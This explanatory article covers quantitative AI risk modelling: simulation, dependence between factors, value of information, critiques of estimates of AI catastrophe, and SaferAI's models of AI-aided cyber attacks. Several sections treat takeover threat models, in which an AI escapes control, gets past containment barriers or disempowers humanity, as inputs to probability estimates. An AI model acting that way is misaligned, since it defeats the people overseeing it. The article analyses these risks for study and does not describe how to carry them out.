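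Other comparisons favour humans. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review by the forecasting site Metaculus, reports that its professional forecasters scored higher than a team of the best bots in all four quarterly contests between mid-2024 and mid-2025, although one of the differences was not statistically significant. Those contests are old by AI standards, and the bots have been improving steadily. The best AI systems seem to be close to the best humans on ordinary questions, and which group is ahead seems to depend on the test.

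That result transfers to AIRO only in part. The systems that FRI named as level with superforecasters are different from AIRO's ensemble, and the questions differ even more. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* notes that the resolved questions are mostly those with the shortest horizons. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* is enthusiastic about AI forecasters but notes that there is less evidence on how they handle long-term or very strange events. The reasons why human skill at forecasting elections may not extend to catastrophes all apply to the models too, and nobody has tested whether the ensemble's 6% for 2050 is any better than LEAP's 2%.

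Some of AIRO's forecasts could be checked sooner, because the dashboard also covers smaller harms, including cyber incidents and epidemics, at several levels of severity and over periods as short as six months. If the less severe events are common enough, a few years of weekly forecasts could show whether the models are calibrated for harms that do happen. The forecasts might also show when the risk is rising, although FRI will have to separate changes in the world from changes in the ensemble. For example, replacing Opus 5 with a model that puts the risk by 2050 above 6% would raise the median even if nothing else had changed.

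## How are uncertainty intervals carried through a risk model?

A risk estimate usually combines several uncertain numbers, and their separate ranges don't directly give the range of the result. Multiplying all the low ends together, and then all the high ends, usually gives an interval that is too wide. Treating the numbers as independent when they aren't can give an interval that is far too narrow.

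### Monte Carlo simulation step by step

Suppose a firm wants to know its expected yearly loss from AI-aided attacks on its systems. Its model multiplies three risk factors: the number of attacks per year, the share that succeed and the loss per successful attack.

| Risk factor | Median | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks per year | 100 | 33 to 300 |
| Share that succeed | 5% | 1.7% to 15% |
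| Loss per success | $1 million | $0.2 million to $5 million |

Next, the firm fits a distribution to each factor. The first two could be wrong by a factor of 3 either way and the last by a factor of 5. Errors like these suit a lognormal distribution, in which the quantity's logarithm is normally distributed. If the 90% interval runs from the median divided by k to the median times k, the standard deviation of the logarithm is σ = ln(k)/1.645, which is 0.67 for the first two factors and 0.98 for the third. A lognormal distribution can produce a success rate above 100%, but here the chance of that is only about four in a million. For a less certain rate, the firm should choose a distribution that stops at 100%.

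The firm must also state how the factors depend on one another. For now, it assumes that they are independent.

The computer then samples a value for each input. One draw might give 140 attacks, a 3.1% success rate and a loss of $2.4 million per successful attack, which multiply to an expected loss of $10.4 million. Over thousands of draws, the median expected loss is $5 million a year, the mean is $12.6 million, and the 90% interval runs from $0.53 million to $47 million.

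This model is simple enough to check by hand. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its factors, and the variances of independent quantities add, so the variance of the result's logarithm is 0.446 + 0.446 + 0.957 = 1.850. The standard deviation is 1.36, so the 90% interval runs from the median divided by 9.4 to the median times 9.4. The mean of a lognormal distribution is the median times e^(σ²/2), or $5 million × 2.52. Real models usually add, cap and branch as well as multiply, so they have no such formula and need the simulation.

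The mean is much higher than the median because a few draws produce very large losses. About three-quarters of the draws fall below the mean. A firm that multiplied its three best guesses would get $5 million, well under half the expected loss. If it multiplied the three low ends together, and then the three high ends, it would get a range of $0.11 million to $225 million. This range is too wide if the factors are independent, because all three exceed their 95th percentiles in only one draw in 8,000.

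With 10,000 draws, the simulated mean has a standard error of about $0.3 million. More draws would reduce that error, but not the firm's uncertainty about how many attacks to expect. Touzet and colleagues describe the method's main weakness as "garbage in, garbage out".

### When the factors move together

The three factors may well not be independent. If attackers' AI tools are better than the firm expects, it could underestimate all three together, with more attacks than expected, more of them succeeding, and each doing more damage.

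The table shows how much this matters. The correlations are between the logarithms of the factors, where 1 means that the factors always rise and fall together and 0 means that they are independent. In the first row, attacks on the most valuable systems are less likely to succeed, which partly offsets the larger losses.

| Dependence | Mean loss | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate and loss per success correlated at −0.5 | $9.1 million | $0.83 million to $30 million |
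| None | $12.6 million | $0.53 million to $47 million |
| Every pair correlated at 0.5 | $30 million | $0.22 million to $113 million |
| Complete | $73 million | $0.11 million to $225 million |

The median is $5 million in every row, so anyone who looks only at the median will miss the effect. Suppose a $20 million safeguard would remove the loss. With independent factors, the mean loss is below that price and the firm shouldn't buy it. A correlation of only about 0.26 between every pair of factors would raise the mean above $20 million. The firm probably has no data that could distinguish 0.26 from zero.

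One way to add dependence to a simulation is a copula, a function that describes how quantities move together separately from how each behaves alone. Perrier (2025), in *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk*, uses copulas to model work processes in which AI takes over some of the steps. They rest on Sklar's theorem, which states that any joint distribution F can be written as

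F(x₁, …, xₙ) = C(F₁(x₁), …, Fₙ(xₙ)),

where F₁ to Fₙ are the distributions of the separate quantities and C is the copula. An analyst can therefore fit each factor on its own and choose the dependence afterwards.

For a Gaussian copula, the most common kind, the computer draws one normal variable for each factor, using the chosen correlations. It converts each variable to a percentile, then takes the value at that percentile of the factor's own distribution. For example, if the variable for the number of attacks falls at the 80th percentile, the computer uses the 80th percentile of the distribution for the number of attacks.

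A Gaussian copula makes factors less and less connected towards their extremes, which is a weakness for modelling catastrophes because in a real crisis they may become more connected. With a correlation of 0.5, if one factor is in its top 1%, the other is in its own top 1% about 13% of the time. For the top 0.1%, this falls to about 5%. Other copulas, such as the t-copula, keep the extremes connected, but choosing between them requires data on extreme events, which are scarce.

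A Bayesian network instead models why events occur together. It is a diagram in which each node is an event or state, arrows run from causes to effects, and each node has a table of probabilities for every combination of its causes. Take the developer from the first section with two filters that each miss 10% of harmful material. Suppose 10% of harmful requests use disguised wording, and each filter misses 55% of these but only 5% of the rest. Each filter still misses 10% overall. If the filters fail independently once the wording is known, the share that gets past both is

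0.1 × 0.55² + 0.9 × 0.05² = 3.25%,

more than three times the 1% that comes from multiplying the overall rates. The network also works backwards. If a request gets past the first filter, the probability that its wording is disguised rises from 10% to 55%, and the probability that the second filter misses it rises from 10% to 32.5%.

Touzet and colleagues favour these networks because they show the model's assumptions where others can check them. But the diagram is itself a strong assumption and is hard to validate. The tables also grow quickly. For example, a node with ten yes-or-no causes needs 1,024 probabilities. An analyst who has to guess most of them may be better off with a cruder model.

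### Which factor should the firm measure?

Sensitivity analysis shows how much each input matters. The simplest version moves one factor from the low end of its range to the high end and keeps the others at their medians. The firm's result ranges from $1 million to $25 million when the loss per success changes, and from $1.7 million to $15 million when either of the other factors changes. This method is easy to explain, but it ignores what happens when several factors change together.

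Another approach is to divide the variance of the result among the factors. Loss per success accounts for 52% of the log variance (0.957 of 1.850), and the other two factors account for 24% each. These shares depend on the scale. In dollars instead of logarithms, loss per success alone explains 30% of the variance and each of the other factors about 10%. The rest, nearly half, comes from combinations of factors, such as many attacks in the same draw as a high loss per success.

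The statistician Emanuele Borgonovo proposed an index in 2007 that avoids this problem. It measures how far the whole distribution of the result would move, on average, if the analyst learned one factor:

δ = ½ E[∫ |f(y) − f(y | x)| dy].

Here f(y) is the density of the result when the factor is unknown, f(y | x) is its density when the factor is known to equal x, and E averages over the possible values of x. The integral is the area between the two curves. The index can't exceed 1, and it is 0 for a factor that has no effect. It is about 0.32 for loss per success and 0.18 for each of the other factors, whether the result is measured in dollars or in logarithms.

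None of these measures takes the decision into account. The firm can use the method from the second section to calculate how much learning each factor would be worth when deciding whether to buy the $20 million safeguard. Learning the exact loss per success is worth about $3.0 million. The firm would buy the safeguard if that loss was above $2.56 million, and there is a 17% chance that it is. Learning the number of attacks is worth $1.5 million, because the firm would buy the safeguard if there were about 200 attacks or more. Learning the success rate is also worth $1.5 million.

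Learning all three is worth $4.9 million, less than the $6.0 million total of their separate values, because those values partly overlap. A study of past claims that only narrowed the uncertainty in the loss per success from a factor of 5 to a factor of 2 would still be worth about $2.5 million to the firm.

In this example, the factor with the largest share of the variance is also the most valuable to learn, but that isn't always true. Suppose there is a 2% chance that attacks would spread to the firm's customers and make every loss 50 times as large. This possibility accounts for only 14% of the new log variance, the smallest share of any factor, but it raises the mean loss to $25 million, so the firm now buys the safeguard. Finding out whether attacks would spread is worth $7.2 million, because the answer is probably no, in which case the firm could save the price of the safeguard. Learning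 the loss per success, which accounts for 45% of the variance, is worth $6.2 million.

The largest source of uncertainty can also be irrelevant to a different decision. For example, the firm might have to pay a contractor to investigate every attack, and have a choice between paying $10,000 per attack and a flat $1.5 million a year. The loss per successful attack has no effect on this choice, but learning the number of attacks before choosing is worth about $250,000.

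### Keeping chance and ignorance apart

So far, the simulation covers the *expected* yearly loss. The loss in an actual year also depends on chance. A single simulation that mixes chance with ignorance cannot show how much research could narrow the range.

A nested simulation uses two loops. The outer loop represents epistemic uncertainty by drawing possible values for unknown quantities, such as the true attack rate. For each set of values, the inner loop simulates many years in which attacks succeed or fail at random, which represents aleatory uncertainty.

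Suppose the firm could deal with at most ten successful attacks a year. If its best guesses are right, it should expect five, and the chance of more than ten is only 1.4%. (This assumes that the attacks succeed or fail independently, so the count follows a Poisson distribution.) But the outer loop gives a 90% interval of about 1.1 to 24 for the expected number of successes. Across that interval, the chance of more than ten goes from almost zero to almost 100%. Averaged over all runs of the outer loop, it is about 23%.

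The firm should plan on 23%, since that includes everything it doesn't know. But most of this figure comes from the possibility that attacks are much more frequent or effective than the firm thinks, so better information could change it a lot. If another firm faced a 23% chance that came entirely from luck, it would gain nothing from studying the attack rate and should spend the money on protection instead.

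In 1996, Paté-Cornell proposed six levels for treating uncertainty, which Touzet and colleagues reproduce. At level 0, the analyst only identifies the hazard. Level 1 gives a worst case, level 2 a plausible upper bound, and level 3 a best estimate. Level 4 gives a single curve of exceedance probabilities, which mixes chance and ignorance. Level 5 gives a family of curves, one for each set of values in the outer loop, and wider gaps between the curves mean the analyst knows less. Touzet and colleagues recommend the higher levels for major decisions about AI, but a nested simulation with 1,000 draws in each loop needs a million simulated years.

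### Borrowing a distribution from a similar hazard

Each step above needs distributions, and for new uses of AI there is often nothing to fit them to. Perrier suggests borrowing "lookalike" distributions from similar processes. For a warehouse robot controlled by AI, an analyst could start with the picking times of older robots and add a small probability ε of an extreme failure:

F(AI) = (1 − ε) × F(older robots) + ε × F(extreme failures).

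Alternatively, the analyst could start by assuming that the AI system performs like whatever it replaces, then refit the distribution as new data come in and test whether the distribution's shape still fits the data.

This works better for everyday performance than for disasters. If ε is 2%, a thousand uses produce only about 20 extreme failures, too few to show how bad the worst can get. The comparison can also fail in ways that don't show up in the borrowed data. For example, old robots don't face attackers who adapt to them, so an analyst who uses their record for a system open to attack should widen the distribution to allow for that.

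Perrier demonstrates the approach with an invented delivery business that forecasts demand, picks goods in a warehouse and delivers them. He compares using no AI, using AI only for picking, and using AI for all three stages. He uses a Gaussian copula and, separately, a Markov chain, which moves with set probabilities between states such as working, minor failure and major failure. The figures are in arbitrary units of cost or time.

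| Method | Use of AI | Mean | 95th percentile | Mean of the worst 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copula | None | 13.0 | 42.8 | 50.5 |
| Copula | Picking only | 10.9 | 37.8 | 44.8 |
| Copula | All stages | 11.8 | 30.6 | 63.1 |
| Markov chain | None | 39.6 | 91.4 | 129.8 |
| Markov chain | Picking only | 40.4 | 127.6 | 165.6 |
| Markov chain | All stages | 43.9 | 166.6 | 210.8 |

With the copula, full use of AI has the best 95th percentile but the worst average beyond it. A manager who looked only at the 95th percentile would choose the option with the most severe failures. With the Markov chain, full use of AI is the worst option on every measure. The recommendation therefore depends on the method and its assumptions, and no interval from either simulation would show this.

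Perrier presents the numbers as hypothetical, and they aren't evidence that AI makes disasters worse, because he put the rare extreme failures into the model himself. One of these inputs doesn't work as he intended. He gives the AI forecaster a small chance of an "extreme" error with a mean of 3.7, but its ordinary errors have a standard deviation of 10, so the "extreme" errors are mostly smaller than the ordinary ones. Readers can find this mistake because Perrier reports the forecaster's numbers, but they can't check the extreme delays in picking and delivery, or the correlations between stages, in the same way because he doesn't report numbers for those.

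### Does uncertainty make AI catastrophe less likely?

*‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an essay for a contest run by the philanthropic organisation Future Fund, argues that people overestimate the risk of a catastrophe caused by out-of-control artificial general intelligence (AGI) because they ignore uncertainty about the steps that lead to it. AGI is, broadly, AI that can match people across most kinds of work. The essay considers the risk assuming that someone builds AGI, and takes the steps from a 2021 report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith.

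The author surveyed 42 members of online communities interested in AI risk, 14 of whom described themselves as experts to some degree. They gave a probability for each of six steps, assuming that the earlier ones had happened. The average answers were:

- 97.2% that there would be strong incentives to build and use AGI
- 72.8% that aligned systems would be much harder to build than misaligned ones that look attractive
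- 62.5% that nobody would deliberately give AGI a catastrophic task, which would be a different kind of disaster
- 85.1% that AGI would get inputs that gave it the power to do great damage
- 57.0% that this would grow until it permanently disempowered nearly all of humanity
- 87.2% that the result would count as an existential catastrophe

Multiplying these gives 18.7%. When the survey asked for the overall probability directly, the average was 23.2%.

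The author then ran a simulation with 5,000 draws. Each draw separately picked one respondent's answer at random for each of the six steps, then multiplied the six answers. The method comes from a 2018 paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord on why nobody has found extraterrestrial civilisations. The essay's headline figure from the simulation was 1.6%. About half the draws were below 3%, and about 5% were at 50% or more.

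The fall from 18.7% to 1.6% looks like an effect of including uncertainty, but most of it comes from the choice of average. The 1.6% is a geometric mean of odds. The ordinary mean of the same draws is about 9.6%. When the draws for each step are independent, the mean of the products equals the product of the means, however wide the distributions are. The 9.6% is therefore what anyone would get by multiplying the ordinary averages of the six answers, without a simulation. (It is lower than 18.7% because the survey averages above are also geometric means of odds, which give extra weight to answers close to 100%.)

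For most decisions, the ordinary mean is the right summary. Suppose the risk is equally likely to be 10% or 0.1%. The probability of catastrophe is then 5.05%, but the geometric mean of odds gives about 1%. An insurer who covered many independent risks of this kind at the 1% price would soon go bankrupt. The previous section mentioned the geometric mean of odds as a way to pool several people's forecasts, but the simulated draws aren't anyone's forecasts. The essay presents them as different worlds that people might be living in.

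Mixing answers from different people has a further effect. Suppose one respondent gives 20% for every step and another gives 90%. Their overall probabilities are 0.006% and 53%, with a mean of 27%. Mixing their answers at random gives a mean of only 2.8%, because most draws combine some of the pessimist's answers with some of the optimist's. The author later reported what happens when each respondent's six answers stay together:

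| Calculation | Ordinary mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| Answers mixed between respondents | 9.6% | 1.6% |
| Each respondent's answers kept together | 17.3% | 2.3% |

The ordinary mean nearly doubles and is again close to the 18.7% that the essay was meant to correct. The essay acknowledges that the method is very sensitive to correlated answers, but considers the correlations in the survey too small to change the main conclusion. That is reasonable for the geometric mean but hard to defend for the ordinary mean.

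The result also depends on the structure of the calculation, which assumes that all six steps must happen and that there is only one AGI. If containing one system doesn't guarantee containing the next, the model omits most of the chances for things to go wrong. Adding steps would lower the estimate and adding other routes to the same outcome would raise it, but the parameter ranges don't account for either change.

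The essay's better point is that a middling average can hide a mixture of high-risk and low-risk possibilities, and that finding out which is true may be very valuable. It also usefully shows that self-described experts and the whole sample disagreed mainly about the step in which AGI disempowers humanity. The experts gave that step a probability of 75.9%, compared with 57.0% for the whole sample, while the two groups' answers to the other steps were much closer.

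*A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* also uses Carlsmith's steps but takes the probabilities from reviewers of his report. Their median risk of catastrophe is 9.15%. A curve fitted to their answers suggests that about 10% of such experts would put the risk above 17%, and about 5% above 27%.

### Why is the interval around 12.8% so narrow?

A June 2026 preprint estimates a 12.8% probability that humans lose control of advanced AI by 2070, with a 90% interval from 11.3% to 14.4%. The interval is about three percentage points wide, although the event has never happened and experts' estimates of its probability differ by large factors.

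The risk model uses a bow-tie diagram, with threats on the left, the feared event in the middle and its consequences on the right. Each of the six threats has a starting probability and two or three barriers that might stop it. For runaway self-improvement, the starting probability is 15%. Containment fails 60% of the time, limits on computing power 40%, and alignment techniques 45%. Multiplying these gives 1.6%. The combined probability for all six threats is 12.4%, or 12.9% using the mean of each input instead of its most likely value.

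The researchers gave each input a triangular distribution, defined by a lowest, a most likely and a highest value, and ran 1,000 draws. The interval is narrow mainly because they drew all 23 inputs independently, so high draws for some inputs tend to be offset by low draws for others. If the inputs instead rose and fell together, the same published ranges would give a 90% interval from about 6.4% to 23.5%, more than five times as wide, though the central estimate would hardly change.

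Some of the inputs should move together. Alignment techniques are a barrier against three of the threats, and the ranges for all three are identical, yet the simulation treats them as unrelated. If the researchers are too optimistic about alignment for one threat, they are probably too optimistic about it for the others. In the preprint's sensitivity analysis, the researchers moved just the six starting probabilities together from their lowest values to their highest, and the result ranged from 8.2% to 17.9%, about three times as wide as the interval they report for all the inputs.

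The ranges are also narrow to begin with, at ten percentage points either side of each barrier's central value. According to the notes on where these values came from, the researchers often had no direct quote and inferred the number from a general remark. The preprint cites a range of 10% to 80% from another report for loss of control over superintelligent systems, and suggests that its own narrower range reflects greater consistency. That consistency comes from the sampling method, so it isn't a reason to trust the estimate more.

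A different kind of dependence affects the central estimate. Multiplying the barriers' failure rates assumes that they fail independently, even against an AI system actively trying to get past them. In the extreme case, the other barriers against a threat would fail whenever the most reliable one did, and the total would be about 38% instead of 12.4%. The researchers warn that they may have underestimated correlated failures, but the interval doesn't account for this.

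The interval also leaves out threats that aren't on the list and any doubt about whether the problem is divided up correctly. The preprint makes a more basic error in its treatment of consequences. It reports an expected severity of 1.85 on a ten-point scale "conditional on" loss of control and concludes that mitigation would work in most scenarios. The figure can't support that conclusion, because the formula multiplies each consequence by the 12.8% chance that control is lost, so the 1.85 is low mainly because loss of control is unlikely. Without that factor, the six severities add up to about 14, which is above the scale's maximum.

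The preprint is still useful in one respect, because it publishes all its inputs and anyone can recalculate the result. It supports only a much weaker claim, that these particular guesses, combined in this way, give a risk of around one in ten.

### Allowing for a flawed model

No distribution over a model's inputs covers the possibility that the model itself is wrong. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg addressed this in *Probing the Improbable* (2010), which concerns very small probabilities of very large disasters. A scientific argument can fail in its underlying theory, in the model built on the theory or in the calculation. The probability of a disaster X is therefore

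P(X) = P(X | sound) × P(sound) + P(X | flawed) × P(flawed).

Suppose a model estimates a risk at one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that the model is flawed, in which case the risk is one in a thousand. The total risk is 0.99 × 1/1,000,000 + 0.01 × 1/1,000, or about eleven in a million. Ten of the eleven come from the possibility of a flaw. If further work within the model lowered its estimate to one in a billion, the total would fall only to ten in a million. With the original estimate, checks that cut the chance of a flaw to 0.1% would lower the total to about two in a million.

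Allowing for the chance that an analysis is badly flawed almost always raises a very small risk estimate, because an estimate of one in a million can fall only slightly but can rise a lot. An estimate near 13% can move either way. Suppose the 2026 preprint has a 30% chance of being badly flawed. If the risk would average 5% in that case, the total is about 10%. If it would average 40%, the total is about 21%.

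The model can't provide P(flawed) or P(X | flawed), so someone has to estimate them. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* has users weigh Carlsmith's chain of steps against "outside view" arguments, which compare AI with earlier cases, such as one species displacing another. If the chain gives 9%, the outside view gives 1%, and the user gives the chain three times as much weight, the combined estimate is 7%. The weights are personal judgements, but other people can see them and try different ones.

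The same allowance can change an ordinary business decision. Suppose the firm with the $20 million safeguard thinks there is a 5% chance that its model of attacks omits an important route, in which case its expected loss would be $200 million a year. Its overall expected loss rises from $12.6 million to about $22 million, so it should buy the safeguard, assuming the safeguard also blocks the missing route. A review that settled whether the route exists would be worth about $7.0 million, compared with $4.6 million for learning the exact values of all three of the model's factors.

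## What did a full model of AI-aided cyber attacks find?

In December 2025, SaferAI published nine models of AI-aided cyber attacks by criminals and states. The models use expert judgement to convert benchmark scores into a distribution of yearly losses in dollars. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* estimates that the best AI of late 2025 raised the expected loss in seven of the nine scenarios, but it advises against using its exact figures for decisions.

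### Nine scenarios

Each scenario combines an attacker, a target and a type of attack. Attackers range from level 1, amateurs, to level 5, the top units of leading states. The table shows how SaferAI's estimates at the late-2025 level compare with the baseline, in which AI gives attackers no real help. (Ransomware is software that encrypts a victim's data so that criminals can demand payment.)

| Level | Scenario | Expected yearly loss | Chance that an attack succeeds |
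|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Redirecting business payments through deceptive emails | Higher, with the largest increase | Higher |
| 2 | Stealing data and demanding money for it | Higher | Not higher |
| 2 | Stealing passwords to sell to other criminals | Higher | Higher |
| 3 | Overloading a company's online services | Higher | Higher |
| 3 | Ransomware against small and medium enterprises | Higher | Higher |
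| 3 | Ransomware against large enterprises | Lower | Higher |
| 4 | Sabotage of a smaller electricity utility | Higher | Higher |
| 4 | Sabotage of a larger electricity utility | Higher | Higher |
| 5 | Espionage against a weapons manufacturer | Lower | Not higher |

The increases in seven of the nine scenarios are weak evidence about cyber attacks in general. SaferAI picked scenarios in which it expected AI to make a noticeable difference, so most were likely to show an increase.

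### The baseline for ransomware

Every model multiplies four risk factors: the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage caused by each success. To estimate the chance of success, SaferAI splits the attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts attackers' actions into 14 categories.

The ransomware model for small and medium enterprises covers groups of about ten criminals who attack companies with 75 to 250 employees and hope for an average ransom of about $100,000. These are some of its baseline values:

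| Risk factor | 5th percentile | Most likely | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups | 1 | 10 | 40 |
| Attempts per group per year | 75 | 200 | 500 |
| Chance of getting into the network | 25% | 60% | 90% |
| Chance of encrypting the data | 60% | 80% | 90% |
| Chance that the victim pays | 15% | 30% | 50% |

The estimate of ten groups comes from a chain of assumptions. SaferAI starts with 700 groups and individuals who rent ransomware from larger criminal organisations, a figure it extrapolated mainly from one such organisation, LockBit. It assumes that 200 of them are groups of about ten people, that 40% of those groups attack companies of this size, that 40% of those both steal and encrypt data, and that 29% of these get in by the route the scenario covers, which leaves 9.3 groups. For the ends of the range, SaferAI set three of the shares all low, then all high, which usually makes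 an interval too wide, but it also kept the 700 fixed, which makes the interval too narrow.

Criminals don't publish their failures, so SaferAI estimated the number of attempts in three ways. It got 150 a year from a group's working capacity, 350 from past successes, and 400 from the number needed to collect a ransom every month. SaferAI chose 200, giving the most weight to the capacity estimate.

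The two higher figures are based on a technical success rate of about 10%, but the model's own steps imply a lower rate. Nine of the steps can fail, and multiplying their most likely values gives a 6.4% chance of getting through all nine. This is only a rough check, since most likely values don't multiply exactly. At 6.4%, the same reasoning would give about 550 and 630 attempts, both above the model's 95th percentile. At that rate, 200 attempts a year would produce about 13 technical successes and four ransoms, a third of what SaferAI thought a group might need to stay motivated.

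The check also shows that the number of attempts and the chance of success aren't independent. Records of past attacks provide some evidence about the product of the two, so if the chance of success is lower than SaferAI thinks, the groups probably make more attempts than it thinks. Sampling the two separately will tend to overstate the uncertainty in the number of successful attacks.

With the most likely values, ten groups would make 2,000 attempts a year, succeed about 128 times and collect about 38 ransoms. At $100,000 each, the ransoms would total $3.8 million a year, not counting what victims spend to recover their systems.

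### From a test score to a risk factor

SaferAI then asked how each factor would change if attackers had unrestricted access to an AI system that could solve certain tasks. It approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part in two rounds under the IDEA protocol. The experts worked only on this ransomware model. For each of ten risk factors, they considered five tasks of increasing difficulty from Cybench or BountyBench, so each expert had to give 50 estimates with ranges and reasons.

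To save work, SaferAI didn't ask about steps that already succeed at least 85% of the time. This model has four such steps, and the chance that all four succeed is about 59%. Treating them as fixed therefore leaves out a possible increase in successful attacks of up to 1.7 times.

Much of the experts' disagreement was about whether a lack of technical skill is what holds attackers back. Some thought AI would bring in new groups, while others said the main obstacle was being accepted by a criminal organisation (LockBit asked newcomers for a deposit of one bitcoin). Automation could let a group attack more often, but this might also draw police attention. Several experts found it hard to infer from a hacking benchmark whether victims would pay.

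For the other eight models, SaferAI used simulated experts. It gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 five personas, including a malware analyst and a threat intelligence analyst, and asked each for estimates. A human expert then checked the results for implausible values.

Applying these estimates to a real AI system requires another approximation, because the experts assumed that an AI able to solve one task can also solve every easier one. The best BountyBench result SaferAI knew of came from an OpenAI coding agent that solved five tasks, which SaferAI had ranked 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41 by difficulty. Those ranks add up to 113, so SaferAI treated the agent as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks, whose ranks add up to 105 (adding the 15th would exceed 113). The agent had solved only two of those 14, plus three much harder tasks. If one hard skill is enough to open a new route for attackers, this conversion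 will understate the danger. But the agent had three tries at each task, which makes it look more reliable than it was.

### Keeping each expert's estimates together

Next, SaferAI fitted a distribution to each estimate. For probabilities it used a beta distribution, which stays between 0% and 100%. For counts and dollar amounts it used a PERT distribution, which has a minimum (a), a most likely value (m) and a maximum (b). Its mean is (a + 4m + b)/6.

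The mean can be well above the most likely value. A PERT distribution from 0 to 70 that peaks at 10 has a 95th percentile of about 40, close to SaferAI's baseline for the number of groups, and a mean of about 18. It also assigns no probability to values above 70. A hard maximum may be reasonable for the number of groups, but it is a poor fit for damage, where one extreme case can outweigh hundreds of ordinary ones.

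Each run of the Monte Carlo simulation picks one expert at random and draws the values for all the factors from that expert's distributions. This avoids the problem in the essay on "dissolving" AI risk, where mixing different people's answers lowered the average.

The method preserves experts' general optimism or pessimism. It doesn't capture links within one expert's uncertainty, because the simulation still draws that expert's factors independently. For example, it would lose an expert's belief that if AI turns out to help with one step, it will help with the next one too.

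### What raised the risk

Emails that redirect payments showed the largest increase at the late-2025 level. The simulated experts explained that AI could already write personalised messages and collect information about victims. But neither benchmark tests skill at manipulating people, so this increase seems to depend on Claude's prior knowledge of AI rather than on the benchmark scores that are supposed to determine it.

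SaferAI also estimated the risk from an AI that could solve the hardest of the selected tasks. Estimated losses rose again, and in some cases the simulated experts expected a sudden change. For the larger electricity utility, for example, they thought existing AI couldn't give meaningful help with the most sophisticated part of the attack, but that an AI able to solve the hardest tasks probably could.

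Two pairs of scenarios tested whether AI lets attackers move on to bigger targets. The ransomware pair showed little sign of this, since the number of groups attacking large enterprises barely rose, while the number attacking smaller ones increased. For electricity utilities, the number of attackers grew more for the larger target, but the number of successful attacks grew less.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* reports that the distributions of expected loss became wider in almost every model as AI capability rose. Some of this widening is due to scale, since tripling every value in a distribution also triples its spread in dollars without making anyone less certain in relative terms. The nine human experts' distributions are better evidence of growing uncertainty, because they still had heavier tails at higher capability levels after SaferAI adjusted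 for scale. This makes sense because nobody has yet seen what such an AI can do. The simulated experts' distributions showed no such pattern.

No single factor accounted for most of the uncertainty. Borgonovo's index, which measures how much learning one factor's value would shift the whole distribution, was similar for all four factors. So a study that determined the number of attackers, for example, would still leave most of the range.

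### Dividing up the increase

To see where the extra risk came from, SaferAI used Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among the factors that produced it. Suppose AI doubles the number of groups, multiplies attempts by 1.5, triples the chance of success and leaves damage unchanged. The loss rises ninefold, say from $1 million to $9 million. The higher chance of success adds $2 million if it is applied first, but $6 million if it is applied last, when the other changes have already raised the loss to $3 million.

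A Shapley value settles this by averaging a factor's contribution over every possible order:

φᵢ = average of [f(with factor i changed) − f(without)].

SaferAI sets f to the logarithm of the total risk. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so the order no longer matters, and each factor's contribution is the logarithm of the ratio of its mean with AI to its baseline mean. In the example, the chance of success gets 50% of the credit, the number of groups 32%, attempts 18% and damage nothing.

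SaferAI found that no single factor drove the increase in all nine models. The number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor, and the simulated experts' reasons for this included the risk of detection and limited infrastructure. The factors' shares of the increase were less extreme at the higher capability level.

These percentages show how a change in risk is divided among the factors, but not how large the change is, so a 5% rise and a ninefold rise can have the same percentages. If AI doubled the chance of success and halved the number of attempts, the total risk would stay the same, but the method would report shares of 50% and −50%. The shares also don't show where protection would do the most good. When risk is a product of four factors, halving any one of them halves the risk, even if AI hasn't changed that factor. A defender should therefore compare the cost of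 reducing each factor.

### Do simulated experts agree with human ones?

The ransomware model for smaller companies is the only one with estimates from both human and simulated experts. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average and never more than 15% away. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of groups or the size of the damage, were often lower than the human experts', by up to 70%.

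The agreement on probabilities is less impressive than it looks, because there isn't much room to disagree. If a step already succeeds 80% of the time, AI can add at most 20 percentage points. Quantities have no such ceiling, and errors in them multiply. If the simulated experts' estimates are 54% lower than the human experts' on each of three quantities, their total is about a tenth as large. In some comparisons, the human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk was more than ten times the simulated experts' estimate.

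The two groups judged slightly different AIs. The human experts saw only half as many tasks, so SaferAI had to represent the late-2025 level with different tasks for each group. On Cybench, the human experts' task had taken the fastest human team 11 minutes, while the simulated experts' task had taken 43. The human experts predicted larger increases even though they were imagining an AI that was weaker on that benchmark.

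SaferAI suggests that its total risk estimates could be systematically too low because the simulated experts resemble its more conservative human ones. The instructions for the simulated experts may have contributed, since they described one of them, a specialist in network defence, as making conservative estimates of attackers' capabilities. But the human estimates could just as easily be too high, since nobody knows the true values. The human total was also so skewed that its mean lay above the 75th percentile, so fewer than a quarter of the draws accounted for a large part of the mean.

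The simulated experts also disagreed with one another less than the human experts did. Five personas of one model share its training and blind spots, so their agreement adds little confidence. They sometimes predicted less risk from an AI that could solve a harder task, even though SaferAI had told them that the AI could also solve all the easier ones. They may have reacted to how relevant each task seemed to the attack. The human experts saw all the tasks at once, which may have encouraged them to give estimates that rose with task difficulty.

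Human experts made mistakes too. One gave a value three times lower than the baseline, apparently without noticing, and another gave the same answer for every task. SaferAI also checked whether experts far from the group's average gave wider ranges, as they arguably should if they respect their colleagues' judgement. The correlation averaged 0.38 and varied from 0.08 to 0.8, so some experts seemed to take disagreement into account much more than others.

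### Two falls that may not be real

One of the two estimated falls implies that AI makes states worse at espionage, which would be surprising. The simulated experts' reason was that existing AI tools could mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. They expected only small effects, but these multiply, so a 10% reduction in each of four factors lowers the total by 34%.

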